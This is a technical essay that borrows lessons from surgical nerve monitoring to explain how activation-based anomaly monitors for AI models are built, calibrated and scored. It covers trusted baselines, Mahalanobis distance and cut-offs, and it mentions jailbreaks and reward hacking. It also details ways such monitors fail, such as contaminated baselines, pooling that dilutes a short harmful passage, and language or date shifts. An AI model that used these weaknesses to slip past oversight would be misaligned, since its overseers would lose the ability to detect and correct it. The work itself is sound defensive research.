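Patients often cool during surgery, and cold nerves conduct more slowly. Toleikis and colleagues put the effect at 0.75–1.0 ms of extra latency per degree Celsius. For a response at 20 ms, the 10% limit is 2 ms, so the cooling needed to reach it without any injury is between

$$\frac{2}{1.0} = 2\ ^\circ\text{C} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{2}{0.75} \approx 2.7\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

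Mild cooling delays the response but barely reduces its amplitude, so a late response of normal size suggests that the patient is cold. Anaesthetics usually affect amplitude more than latency. In one study, very high doses of the opioid remifentanil cut amplitude by 20–80% but lengthened latency by less than 10%.

Low blood pressure is harder to classify because it can cause injury. Cortical responses begin to change when blood flow in the cortex drops below about 18 ml per 100 g of tissue per minute, and they lose about half their amplitude at around 15 ml. If flow stays this low, the damage can become permanent. So even when low blood pressure fully explains an alarm, the warning may still be correct. More generally, knowing that a covariate caused a deviation doesn't show that the deviation is harmless.

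### What the team does after an alarm

In McDevitt's hospital, the person monitoring first asks a second specialist to confirm the change. They check the cables, electrodes and equipment, then look at whether the change affects one side or both and whether it also appears in a control response from above the surgical site. The team then looks for a recent drug dose or a shift in blood pressure, depth of anaesthesia or blood gases, and corrects any problem it finds. If the patient has just been turned face down, the team repositions the neck and torso.

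If the alarm persists or surgery seems to be the cause, the team raises blood pressure by about 10 mmHg, lightens the anaesthetic if appropriate and stimulates more strongly. Meanwhile, the surgeon considers whether a screw, traction, bleeding or heat from a drill could have harmed the nerves.

Comparing responses across the body helps clinicians find the cause of a change. A drug or a fall in blood pressure tends to reduce responses from both the arms and legs, whereas an injury to the spinal cord at chest level would leave the arm responses intact. Acharya, Palukuri and colleagues (2017) also concluded in *Transcranial Motor Evoked Potentials during Spinal Deformity Corrections* that clinicians can use the type of alarm to distinguish a general problem from a local one.

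Luo's team gave the surgeon a temporary warning if amplitude fell below half the baseline and neither equipment nor anaesthesia explained the drop. The next recording confirmed or cancelled the warning. Each recording averaged 100–200 flashes at 1.1 per second, so confirmation took roughly one and a half to three minutes. Repeating a measurement removes false alarms caused by random noise, but not those caused by low body temperature or deep anaesthesia, which affect both recordings.

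Other teams tell the surgeon immediately and investigate afterwards. This interrupts more operations but saves time when the injury is real. According to Toleikis and colleagues, patients usually avoid a new loss of movement or sensation if the signal recovers within 30–40 minutes, and such losses become more likely after 40–60 minutes. Waiting 10 minutes to see whether a change lasts uses up a quarter to a third of the safer period.

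If a signal stays low and the team can't find the cause, they can wake the patient during the operation and ask them to move their feet. This wake-up test is slow and has its own risks, but it checks the function the surgeon wants to protect.

### How often alarms are false

Chen, Tanaka and colleagues reviewed 103 operations for scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, in *Importance of Intraoperative Neuromonitoring for Corrective Surgery* (2025). Motor evoked potential (MEP) alarms occurred in 16 patients, of whom only two woke with a deficit, so precision was 12.5%. The false-positive rate was about 14% (14 of the 101 patients without a deficit). No patient woke with a deficit without an earlier alarm, but with only two deficits, that is weak evidence of high sensitivity.

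By contrast, Ibrahim, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Neurophysiological Intraoperative Monitoring during Spinal Cord and Spine Surgery*, reported false alarms in only two of 114 patients without deficits, using the traditional limits for SEPs alongside other tests. Monitoring missed three of the seven deficits they counted. Their false-alarm rate isn't directly comparable with Chen's, because Chen's team raised an alarm when MEPs fell by 50%, while many teams wait for a fall of 80%, and Ibrahim's team counted an alarm as true if the signal recovered after treatment.

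The best data on the causes of false alarms come from La Poche, Montgomery and colleagues (2026), in *Physiologic and anesthetic predictors of false-positive motor-evoked potential alerts*. They followed 99 children having spinal surgery at one hospital. Of the 15 who had MEP alarms, 13 had at least one false alarm and three had a true one; one child had both. Surgical teams delayed six operations by an average of 14.5 minutes because they mistook the effects of anaesthesia for injury, and surgeons abandoned one operation.

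False alarms tended to occur under deep anaesthesia. The study measured depth with the bispectral index, an EEG-based score from 0 (no brain activity) to 100 (fully awake). The index averaged 29 during false alarms, 54 during true ones and 40 when the MEPs were stable. Body temperature was also lower during false alarms (35.6 °C) than during true ones (36.9 °C).

The infusion rate of propofol, the main anaesthetic, didn't differ significantly between these groups. Children seem to have reached different depths of anaesthesia on similar doses, so clinicians would not have detected the problem from the dose alone.

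The index was 44 or below in 87.5% of the false alarms, but a team that dismissed every alarm in this range would also dismiss about one in eight true ones. No true alarm occurred below 34, though the 13 true readings came from three children, so this is weak evidence for a safe cut-off. One child also accounted for 30% of the false readings, and the statistical tests treated repeated readings from the same child as independent.

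The labels also have a weakness. The surgical team called an alarm true if something the surgeon had just done could explain it. They didn't formally use the bispectral index for this, but they learned to recognise the anaesthetic pattern during the study, which may have influenced their judgement.

Chen's team tested six factors and found that only blood loss significantly predicted alarms. It averaged 1,561 ml in patients with alarms and 1,072 ml in the others. But six independent tests would produce at least one result this significant, or close to it, by chance about a quarter of the time. The result also covers all alarms, including true ones, and heavy bleeding can starve the spinal cord of oxygen.

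### Scoring an alarm after the team has acted

When a surgeon loosens a rod after an alarm, and the signal recovers and the patient wakes up well, the alarm may have prevented paralysis or the patient may never have been in danger. Skinner and Holdefer (2014) call this the treatment paradox in *Intraoperative Neuromonitoring Alerts That Reverse With Intervention*. Nobody can properly examine the patient's nerves when the signal falls, and by the end of the operation the treatment may have changed the outcome.

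Studies score these recovered alarms in different ways, and the choice of scoring rule can matter more than the monitor's performance. *Analysis of 5317 Consecutive Pediatric Spinal Deformity Intraoperative Neuromonitoring (IONM) Alerts* (Bozorgmehr, Rakers and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent series, found alarms in 223 of 5,317 operations. *Spinal intradural extramedullary tumors* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) reported nine alarms in 87 tumour operations. The last three columns of this table show the precision calculated from each study's counts under three scoring rules.

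| Study | Patients or operations with alarms | Recovered, no new deficit | New deficit | Recovered alarms false | Recovered alarms left out | Recovered alarms true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bozorgmehr and colleagues | 223 | 150 | 34 | 15% | 38% | 83% |
| McDevitt and colleagues | 19 | 13 | 3 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Yu and colleagues | 9 | 3 | 6 | 67% | 100% | 100% |

Yu's team defined recovered alarms as true alarms but counted them as false in its results, so it reported a precision of 67% instead of the 100% that follows from its own definition.

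Kundnani, Zhu and colleagues (2010), in *Multimodal intraoperative neuromonitoring in corrective surgery for adolescent idiopathic scoliosis*, argue that an alarm should count as true if the signal recovers after treatment, because the alarm may reflect a temporary but important change in the spinal cord. They think an alarm should count as false only if the signal change goes away without treatment or persists without a deficit. Toleikis and colleagues also count an alarm as true if it leads to treatment, the signal improves and the patient has no deficit.

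But false alarms can also respond to treatment. Lightening the anaesthetic will restore a signal that deep anaesthesia had suppressed. McDevitt's protocol also strengthens the stimulation, which could enlarge the MEPs without any change in the spinal cord, because the team didn't normally use maximal stimulation for them. Signals can even recover by themselves. One of Luo's patients lost the visual response for no reason the team could find, and it returned after 30 minutes.

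Bozorgmehr's team suggests that treatment may have reduced spinal cord dysfunction from 4.2% of patients during surgery to 0.6% when they woke. The 4.2% is the share of patients with alarms, so this comparison counts every alarm as real dysfunction. A rough alternative estimate comes from the 63 patients whose signals never recovered, of whom 24 (38%) woke with a new deficit. If the 160 whose signals did recover had faced the same risk, about 61 would have woken with a deficit, instead of the 10 who did. That estimate may be too high, because signals that recover probably reflect milder problems, or too low, because surgeons treated many of the 63 as well.

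Skinner and Holdefer propose judging each recovered alarm by the guidelines that epidemiologists use to infer causes, such as timing and plausibility. In another of Luo's patients, the visual response disappeared three minutes after the surgeon clipped an artery and returned two minutes after the surgeon released the clip. This timing is good evidence that the clip caused the loss, but it doesn't show that leaving the clip in place would have damaged the patient's sight.

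Whether an alarm counts as false also depends on how patients are checked afterwards. McDevitt's team compared scores on a five-point disability scale before surgery and three months later. One child whose signal never fully recovered developed weakness from a damaged nerve root in the neck, but the child's score did not change, so the alarm would look false if judged by that scale alone.

A controlled trial could measure how many alarms are correct, but some surgeons would have to ignore the warnings, which McDevitt and colleagues describe as an ethical dilemma. AI developers could in principle run this test on a copy of a model by letting it continue in an isolated environment after a flag and checking whether harm follows. The result would be informative only if the copy behaved as it would have in real use.

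## Choosing the trusted data and the activations to record

A model's baseline has to come from its own earlier runs, like a patient's reference recordings in surgery. The builder first has to fix the model version, decide which runs count as normal, and choose which layers and tokens to record. Some of these choices are hard to reverse, because the builder can't go back and analyse activations that weren't stored.

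### The model version

A baseline is specific to one set of weights. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 27 open models on the same 5,000 texts and recorded each model's largest activation. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, lowered the maximum in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 30,848 to 22,144, mostly by changing late layers, but barely changed it in two smaller versions. A builder therefore can't assume that measurements from a base model apply to the assistant made from it.

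The numerical format and the batch size (how many requests the hardware processes together) also change activations slightly. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied both on three models and found that only 0.076% of probe classifications changed at the last token of the prompt. Detectors that use an activation's nearest neighbours are more sensitive to these changes, because rounding can change which activations are nearest.

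When Khatri ran Gemma 3 4B in float16, the model's later layers produced no valid numbers. Float16 is a 16-bit format that can't represent anything above 65,504, and Chen and colleagues measured values of up to 245,760 in the same model.

### Where trusted data comes from

Curated prompts are the easiest to check, but real users write differently. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers set thresholds to allow 5% false positives on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a public collection written by Databricks employees. The false positive rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts but rose on prompts from real users. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference, and the number of prompts used to set the thresholds didn't explain the gap.

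A narrow trusted set can also make a detector look better than it is. In the original version of the task that Johnston and colleagues used, every normal prompt contained the name Alice. They replaced Alice with 16 Alice-like names and put only four of them in the trusted set. Detection on Mistral got worse or did not improve on every dataset except modular addition. The detector had probably been detecting both the name and how the model reached its answer.

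For agents (models that act through tools), a developer can instead keep only the runs that are checked and found successful. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, did this with customer-service agents, counting a run as successful if it left the database in the correct state. Getting enough successful runs can be difficult. Only 64 of the 660 runs in their main dataset succeeded, and they estimated that a weaker agent would need roughly a thousand runs to produce as many. Successful runs probably also over-represent easy tasks, so a normal run on a hard task may look abnormal.

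Ordinary traffic is plentiful and resembles the data the monitor will run on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used random traffic, stripped of personal information, as harmless examples for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Assuming that random traffic is harmless is reasonable in this case because such requests are rare, but it would be a bad assumption for reward hacking, which Goodfire found in at least half of the runs it measured.

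A sensible compromise is to start with recent traffic, remove runs that fail outcome checks or trigger existing classifiers, and have people review a random sample of the rest. If they find no faults in 300 runs, the true share of faulty runs is probably below 1%, counting only faults that the reviewers can recognise. Adding even a little real traffic to a curated set may also help. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that adding as few as 256 examples from the intended use improved probes significantly.

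### Undetected failures in the trusted set

Suppose normal runs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on some measurement, and a fault shifts the measurement by $\delta$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the trusted set contains this fault, the estimated mean and standard deviation become

$$\hat\mu = \varepsilon\delta, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2}$$

A typical new run with the same fault then scores

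$$z = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2}} < \sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

With a shift of $\delta = 6$ and a clean trusted set, the faulty run scores 6. If 5% of the trusted set is faulty, it scores about 3.5, and at 20% it scores 1.8, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96. Once the faulty share passes about 21%, a typical faulty run scores below that threshold no matter how large the shift is.

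Detectors that learn more complex descriptions of normal data have a similar problem. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains that training pushes the anomaly score towards zero at every training point, including the anomalies. The method filters out suspicious points using a copy of the detector that lags behind the one being trained. Without the lag, points the detector already scored as abnormal would look even more abnormal at the next step.

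Developers rarely know how contaminated their data is. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) addresses this by training a network to reconstruct each example, tracking how the reconstructions develop early in training, and removing examples that fall in sparse regions. Both methods come from work on other kinds of data. On a model's activations, they might also remove rare but legitimate tasks, just as the Cuban EEG screening removed healthy people with unusual recordings.

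Contamination does less damage in some cases. Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs to a trusted set of 21 successes until failures made up 30% of it, and AUROC hardly changed (0.842 before, 0.849 after). They computed the baseline from individual steps, and the agent in a failed run behaved normally for most steps before giving up, so far fewer than 30% of the steps were abnormal. A fault that affects every step would probably do more damage. AUROC measures only the ranking of runs, so it would not show whether the baseline had widened and lowered every score.

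### Correct answers from flawed reasoning

A successful outcome doesn't show that the model reached it in a normal way. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with 7–8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50–69% of correct answers came with flawed reasoning, though a different cut-off on the reasoning-quality score would change that share.

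*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks reasoning step by step, found that 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer, so an outcome check would let them in. Sometimes the model relied on a remembered fact instead of the document it had been given, and the fact happened to match. Sometimes it made a mistake and corrected it later. The 50–69% figure matters more for a trusted set because it is the share of successes that have a flaw.

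Another weakness of outcome checks for agents is that they can pass a run that ends with the agent handing the task to a human. This could happen in some of the customer-service tasks that Naagarajan and Streif used, because those tasks required no change to the database.

If half of the trusted runs involve shortcuts, the baseline will include shortcuts as normal behaviour. A developer can remove runs whose written reasoning looks flawed, but written reasoning is only indirect evidence of what happens inside a model, and the remaining runs will be fewer and probably involve easier tasks. The developer can instead keep all the runs and accept that the detector will find departures from the model's usual behaviour, which includes its bad habits.

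### Which layers to record

Researchers disagree about which layer is best to record. Kramár and colleagues read activations from the middle of the model, while Naagarajan and Streif got their best results from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This may be because the two teams were trying to detect different things. A middle layer can represent what a request is about, whereas the last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token and may be more informative about what an agent is about to do.

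Choosing the layer with the highest AUROC requires labelled failures. A builder who has none can create artificial faults for the comparison, or store every layer and decide later. For Llama 3.1 8B, storing every layer's activations at one token takes about 260 kilobytes, at two bytes per number. A trusted set of 20,000 runs therefore needs about 5 gigabytes for one token per run, or about 1.6 terabytes for every token of 300-token replies.

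### Which tokens to record

Naagarajan and Streif recorded activations at the last prompt token before each of the agent's actions, because every step has one whatever the agent does next. In chat models, this token is usually the same formatting token each time, which reduces variation in the activations caused by the current token. That variation can be large. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) found that the task and the current token together explain most of the variance in activations late in a long context, and that they explain more of it in later layers.

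The last prompt token also comes before small rounding differences can change the generated text. Khatri had each model always pick its most likely next token, but changing the batch size in bfloat16, another 16-bit format, still made 25% of replies diverge by the 20th token. Probe verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the generated tokens had diverged.

This activation can't reflect anything that goes wrong while the model is writing, so a monitor for faulty code should probably also record the activation at the last token of the reply.

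The first token is a poor choice for a baseline. According to *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), its norm (the length of the activation vector) is 10 to 100 times that of ordinary tokens, and Qwen3 8B sometimes has a second such token, often a digit. The researchers excluded tokens whose squared norm was more than 20 times the layer's median, which corresponds to a norm more than about 4.5 times the typical one. A baseline could use the same rule, but the builder should count how often it applies, since it would also exclude tokens where a fault had made the activations unusually large.

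### Whether to pool over tokens

Pooling combines many tokens or steps into one score. An average can dilute a short harmful passage in a long document, while a maximum can pick out one odd token among thousands of harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, set thresholds on short prompts, and then tested them on very long ones, with the harmless prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens:

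| Pooling method | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over tokens, worst version | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted mean in any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Another version of maximum pooling flagged only 7.8% of the harmless prompts, so the method doesn't always produce a rate as high as 82.1%. Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute. Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with baseline detectors, though the same dilution and accumulation should occur in them.

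The number of steps in an agent's run matters for the same reason. If each normal step has an independent 1% chance of crossing a threshold, a five-step run has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 50-step run has a 39% chance. Naagarajan and Streif scored each run by its most abnormal step, but that rule was best or tied for best on only three of 13 datasets. Averaging the three most abnormal steps tended to work better on arithmetic, where a mistake disturbed several steps slightly.

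### Covariates for models

A model's normal activity depends on the task, the language, the length of the prompt, the token position, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the available tools and the sampling settings. A baseline may need to account for any of these, as EEG norms account for age.

Language has the largest measured effect. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined a Mahalanobis detector on Gemma 2 9B with a guard model, a separate classifier for unsafe text. The researchers set the thresholds to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations. The combination flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the trusted set cut the rate to 7.6%, still far above the 1% target, without reducing the share of misaligned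 behaviour detected.

Many chat models automatically insert the current date into the system prompt, and this date can change a probe's error rates. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) changed only the date and rescored probes for harmful prompts on Llama 3.2 3B. With the date set to 1963, probes calibrated to flag 1% of harmless prompts flagged 10–12%, averaged over the later half of the layers. Some plausible dates instead raised the share of harmful prompts missed from 2.4% to 3.7–4.4%. Anyone who records a trusted set in a single day should therefore fix the date in the prompt or record on many dates.

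The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* often raised false alarms on very short messages without context, such as "What's the schedule?".

The evidence is mixed on whether each task needs its own baseline. Naagarajan and Streif recommend a separate baseline for each domain, but in their larger dataset a baseline from airline or retail tasks ranked runs from the other domain nearly as well. This doesn't show that the same threshold would work in both. They also found that a baseline from runs without random sampling gave an AUROC of 0.793 on runs with it, compared with 0.814 for a new baseline. That difference is small and was measured on 150 runs. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the effect of adding a tool alone.

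A builder can't give every combination of covariates its own baseline. Five tasks, four languages and three ranges of prompt length make 60 groups, so a trusted set of 20,000 runs would leave an average of only 333 runs per group to describe vectors of 4,096 numbers. It makes sense to separate only the groups that differ substantially. A covariate should also be something the fault can't change. Prompt length usually qualifies, but reply length doesn't, because a fault may make replies longer and adjusting for length would then hide it.

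### What pooling different tasks does

Suppose half of a model's traffic is coding and half is chat. On some measurement, coding runs have a mean of 10 and chat runs a mean of 20, each with a standard deviation of 1 (invented figures). The pooled mean is 15, and the pooled standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.1$$

A coding run at 15 is very unusual, five standard deviations from the coding mean, but its z-score against the pooled baseline is 0. With a threshold of ±1.96, the pooled baseline would flag a coding run only below 5 or above 25.

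Separate baselines solve this but require the right label for each run. An ordinary coding run mislabelled as chat would score −10.

Suppose a legitimate but rare task has measurements centred on 30. It scores about 2.9 against the pool every time, so the monitor keeps flagging it. Adding examples of the task to the pool barely helps, since it would still score about 2.8 even if it made up 1% of the trusted set, so the task needs its own baseline.

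The 20 Swahili conversations worked much better than this, probably because activations have thousands of dimensions. If Swahili shifts activations in directions where the other conversations hardly vary, a few examples can greatly increase the estimated variance in those directions.

### The shape of activation distributions

The pool in this example has two modes, or peaks, and a bell curve fitted to it would be centred on 15, where there are almost no runs. Measurements from 2024 on GPT-2 and Pythia models with at most about a billion parameters also showed minor peaks and heavier tails than a bell curve. But they combined all the coordinates of a layer into one distribution, and a baseline also needs to describe how each coordinate varies from run to run.

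More recent work has focused on a few very large values, called massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as a handful of coordinates hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at a single token position and nearly constant across inputs. Chen and colleagues counted a value as massive if it exceeded 100 and was more than 1,000 times the median size of the coordinates at the same token. By this definition, 20 of the 24 models in their main comparison had massive activations, and three of the four exceptions were Qwen3.5 models. The largest value in each model ranged from the low hundreds to 696,320, and in 22 of the 24 it was in the residual stream.

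Very large activations can dominate a baseline. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with very large middle-layer activations, one or two directions explained 50–90% of the variance in those layers, while in other models it took hundreds of directions to explain as much. An ordinary distance would then measure little except differences along the dominant directions.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation reduces this problem, but it can exaggerate small changes in coordinates that barely vary across the trusted set. In bfloat16, for example, neighbouring numbers around 696,320 are 4,096 apart. If a coordinate had that value throughout the trusted set, a change of one rounding step would look like an enormous deviation. Builders can avoid this by setting a minimum standard deviation or leaving such coordinates out.

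### The record to keep

Anyone who investigates an alarm needs to know what went into the baseline. For the coding assistant in the first section, the record might look like this (details invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, checksum of the weights, bfloat16 |
| Trusted data | 20,000 requests and replies from ordinary traffic, 1–28 September 2026 |
| Exclusions | 1,140 runs that failed their tests, 212 that reviewers rejected, 9 with extreme norms |
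| Layers | All 32 stored, layer 16 scored |
| Token positions | Last token of the reply, no pooling |
| Covariates | English only, prompts up to 8,000 tokens, system prompt version 14 with a fixed date, no tools, temperature 0.7 |
| Date built | 2 October 2026, with the version of the recording code |

If the monitor flagged a request in Welsh, the investigator could see from this record that the baseline contained no Welsh.

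## Modelling the baseline and scoring deviations

After storing the trusted activations, the builder needs a rule that turns each new activation into a deviation score. Let $h$ be the new activation, a vector of $d$ numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), and let $n$ be the number of activations in the trusted set. The methods differ mainly in how much of the shape of the trusted data they describe. A more detailed description can reveal subtler deviations, but it takes more data to estimate.

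### Scoring each coordinate separately

The simplest method treats each coordinate as clinicians treat an EEG feature. It computes the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of every coordinate over the trusted set, converts the new activation to z-scores, and combines them as a root mean square (RMS):

$$s(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

Naagarajan and Streif used this score for their customer-service agents. Dividing by $d$ makes scores comparable across models of different widths, and a typical normal activation scores about 1.

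For an 8-billion-parameter model, the baseline is only 8,192 numbers, and scoring a whole run took 0.35 milliseconds on one processor core. The method also needs little data. Cutting the trusted set from 21 runs to five barely changed how well the score ranked runs, probably because each run supplies several activations and the errors in individual $\sigma_j$ partly cancel out across thousands of coordinates.

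Scoring each coordinate separately ignores correlations between coordinates. If 100 coordinates always move together, this method counts one deviation 100 times. It also misses unusual combinations of individually ordinary values.

### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose two standardised coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, so that when one is high the other usually is too. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have an RMS score of 2, but (2, 2) follows the usual pattern and (2, −2) breaks it. Mahalanobis distance separates them:

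$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. In the example,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D^2 = \frac{x^2 + y^2 - 1.8\,xy}{0.19}$$

For (2, 2) this gives $D^2 = 0.8/0.19 \approx 4.2$, so the distance is about 2.1. For (2, −2) it gives $D^2 = 15.2/0.19 = 80$, so the distance is about 8.9. Both points are 2.83 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but the data have a standard deviation of 1.38 along the direction of (2, 2) and only 0.32 along the direction of (2, −2).

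The method assumes that normal activations form a single elliptical cloud. If the cloud is Gaussian, ranking activations by distance is the same as ranking them by probability density, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, show by taking the logarithm of the Gaussian formula:

$$-\log p(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(h)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The last two terms are the same for every activation.

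"How is BERT surprised? Layerwise detection of linguistic anomalies" fitted a Gaussian to the activations at each layer of three older language models and scored sentences containing different kinds of mistake. In the lower layers, the score mostly tracked how rare a word was. In RoBERTa, the best of the three, grammatical errors such as "won't eating" began to stand out at layers 3–4, while most mismatches of meaning, such as a plane that laughed, stood out only from about layer 9.

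Implausible events did not stand out at any layer. In one set of 120 sentence pairs, the implausible versions included prosecutors accusing sheriffs, instead of defendants, of a crime. RoBERTa's word predictions favoured the plausible version in 94% of the pairs that could be compared, while the Gaussian score favoured it in 49%, which is chance level. So a model can have information that affects its output without its activations becoming abnormal, at least as measured by a Gaussian.

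### The sample-size problem

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so for 4,096 coordinates it has $4{,}096 \times 4{,}097 / 2$, or about 8.4 million, distinct entries. The formula also needs the inverse of this matrix. Once the builder subtracts the estimated mean, $n$ examples can vary in at most $n-1$ directions. With fewer than 4,097 examples, the trusted data therefore have zero variance in at least one direction, and computing the distance would mean dividing by zero.

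Having just over 4,097 examples isn't enough either. The estimated matrix then has some variances that are far too small, and inverting it turns them into huge weights. For Gaussian data, the expected squared distance of a new, perfectly normal activation is

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2] \approx d\,\frac{n-1}{n-d-2}$$

If the builder knew the true covariance, this would equal $d$, and a typical distance would be $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$. The typical distance is about 151 with 5,000 examples, 72 with 20,000, and 65 with 100,000.

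This problem doesn't show up in the trusted examples' own distances. These always average about 64, and with 5,000 examples none can exceed 71, because each example helped to shape the matrix used to score it. A builder who set the threshold from these scores would flag practically every new run. The coding assistant in the first section had 20,000 examples and a threshold of 70, a combination that makes sense only if the company also used shrinkage to reduce the distances.

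Scoring examples against a baseline that includes them can also make simpler methods look better than they are. When Naagarajan and Streif left each successful run out of the baseline used to score it, the AUROC of their RMS score fell from 0.842 to 0.781.

### Approximating the covariance matrix

Shrinkage blends the estimated matrix $S$ with a much simpler one, in which every direction has the same variance. The most common version, by Ledoit and Wolf, is

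$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\lambda)\,S + \lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(S)/d$ is the average variance of the coordinates, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the data by a formula. The resulting matrix is invertible with any number of examples, provided $\lambda$ is above zero. Shrinkage can be worthwhile even for short vectors when there are few examples. *Benchmarking Cyberattack Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure with Benign User Updates* (2026) applies shrinkage to vectors of seven numbers.

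Shrinkage reduces sensitivity in the directions where normal activity varies least. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the correlation in the two-coordinate example falls from 0.9 to 0.72. The distance of (2, −2) drops from 8.9 to 5.3, while that of (2, 2) hardly changes.

Very large activations make this worse. If one direction holds 90% of the total variance, the average variance over all directions is about ten times the average over the others, so even $\lambda = 0.1$ roughly doubles the others' estimated variance. Standardising the coordinates first helps here too.

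Another approach keeps only the principal components, the uncorrelated directions in which the trusted data vary most. If $u_i$ is the $i$-th of these directions and $\ell_i$ is the variance along it, the distance over the top $k$ is

$$D_k(h)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\left(u_i^\top (h-\mu)\right)^2}{\ell_i}$$

A few hundred examples may be enough to estimate the largest components, but deviations outside them don't affect the score. If the builder keeps one component in the two-coordinate example, (2, −2) scores 0. The omitted directions seem to matter in real activations too. Naagarajan and Streif found that most of the difference between failed and successful runs lay outside the main directions of the trusted data. In tests by the research group EleutherAI, restricting Mahalanobis distance to the top components lowered average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.796.

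Johnston and colleagues had fewer examples than dimensions, so for one of their scores they projected activations onto the directions in which the trusted data varied at all. This makes the calculation possible, but it discards any movement in directions the trusted examples never used, which could be the most abnormal part of an activation. A builder can recover some of this information by scoring the length of the discarded part separately.

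A diagonal approximation sets every covariance to zero and keeps only the variances. The distance is then the RMS score multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$, so it also misses unusual combinations of values. Li and colleagues compared the full and diagonal matrices on pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. The full matrix identified the unacceptable sentence 83% of the time, and the diagonal matrix 75.5%. They had about 15,000 words of training text for 768 coordinates, or about 20 per coordinate. The same ratio for Llama 3.1 8B would require about 80,000 activations.

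Factor analysis is a compromise between the full and diagonal matrices. It assumes that a few hidden factors cause most of the correlations and that the remaining variation is independent in each coordinate:

$$C = WW^\top + \Psi$$

$W$ has one column per factor, and $\Psi$ is diagonal. With ten factors, the matrix needs about 45,000 numbers instead of 8.4 million. This form discards correlations that the ten factors can't reproduce. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses it inside a larger model of activations.

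### Why textbook cut-offs fail

Statistical theory supplies ready-made cut-offs for these scores. If the 4,096 standardised coordinates were independent and Gaussian, the sum of their squares would follow a chi-square distribution with 4,096 degrees of freedom. The RMS score would then sit very close to 1, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{8{,}192}} \approx 0.011$$

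A score above 1.033, three standard deviations up, would occur in about 0.1% of normal activations.

The coordinates of real activations are correlated, so their deviations don't average out this well. If the 4,096 coordinates average out only as well as 50 independent ones would, the standard deviation of the score rises to about 0.1, and roughly 35% of normal activations exceed 1.033. Heavy tails widen the distribution further. Mahalanobis distance removes the correlations but not the heavy tails, and errors in the estimated covariance matrix shift all its scores upwards.

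*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) uses a chi-square cut-off for the Mahalanobis distance over five summary scores, such as safety and efficiency. With only five scores and a long history, the covariance estimate should be good, but the cut-off also depends on the scores being Gaussian. There is little reason to trust the cut-off when the distance is computed over thousands of coordinates.

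A builder should instead set the cut-off using the scores of normal runs held out of the baseline, as in the coding-assistant example. The same runs can also be used to combine scores from several layers. The monitor standardizes each layer's score using the mean and standard deviation of that layer's held-out scores, then adds the results. Without standardization, the layer with the most variable scores would dominate the total.

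### Distance to nearest neighbours

Neighbour methods store the trusted activations instead of summarising them. The monitor computes the distance from a new activation $h$ to every stored one and reports the $k$-th smallest, $r_k(h)$. This method assumes nothing about the overall shape of the data, so it works even when coding and chat form separate clusters. It does assume that straight-line distance is meaningful, so the builder should again standardise the coordinates first.

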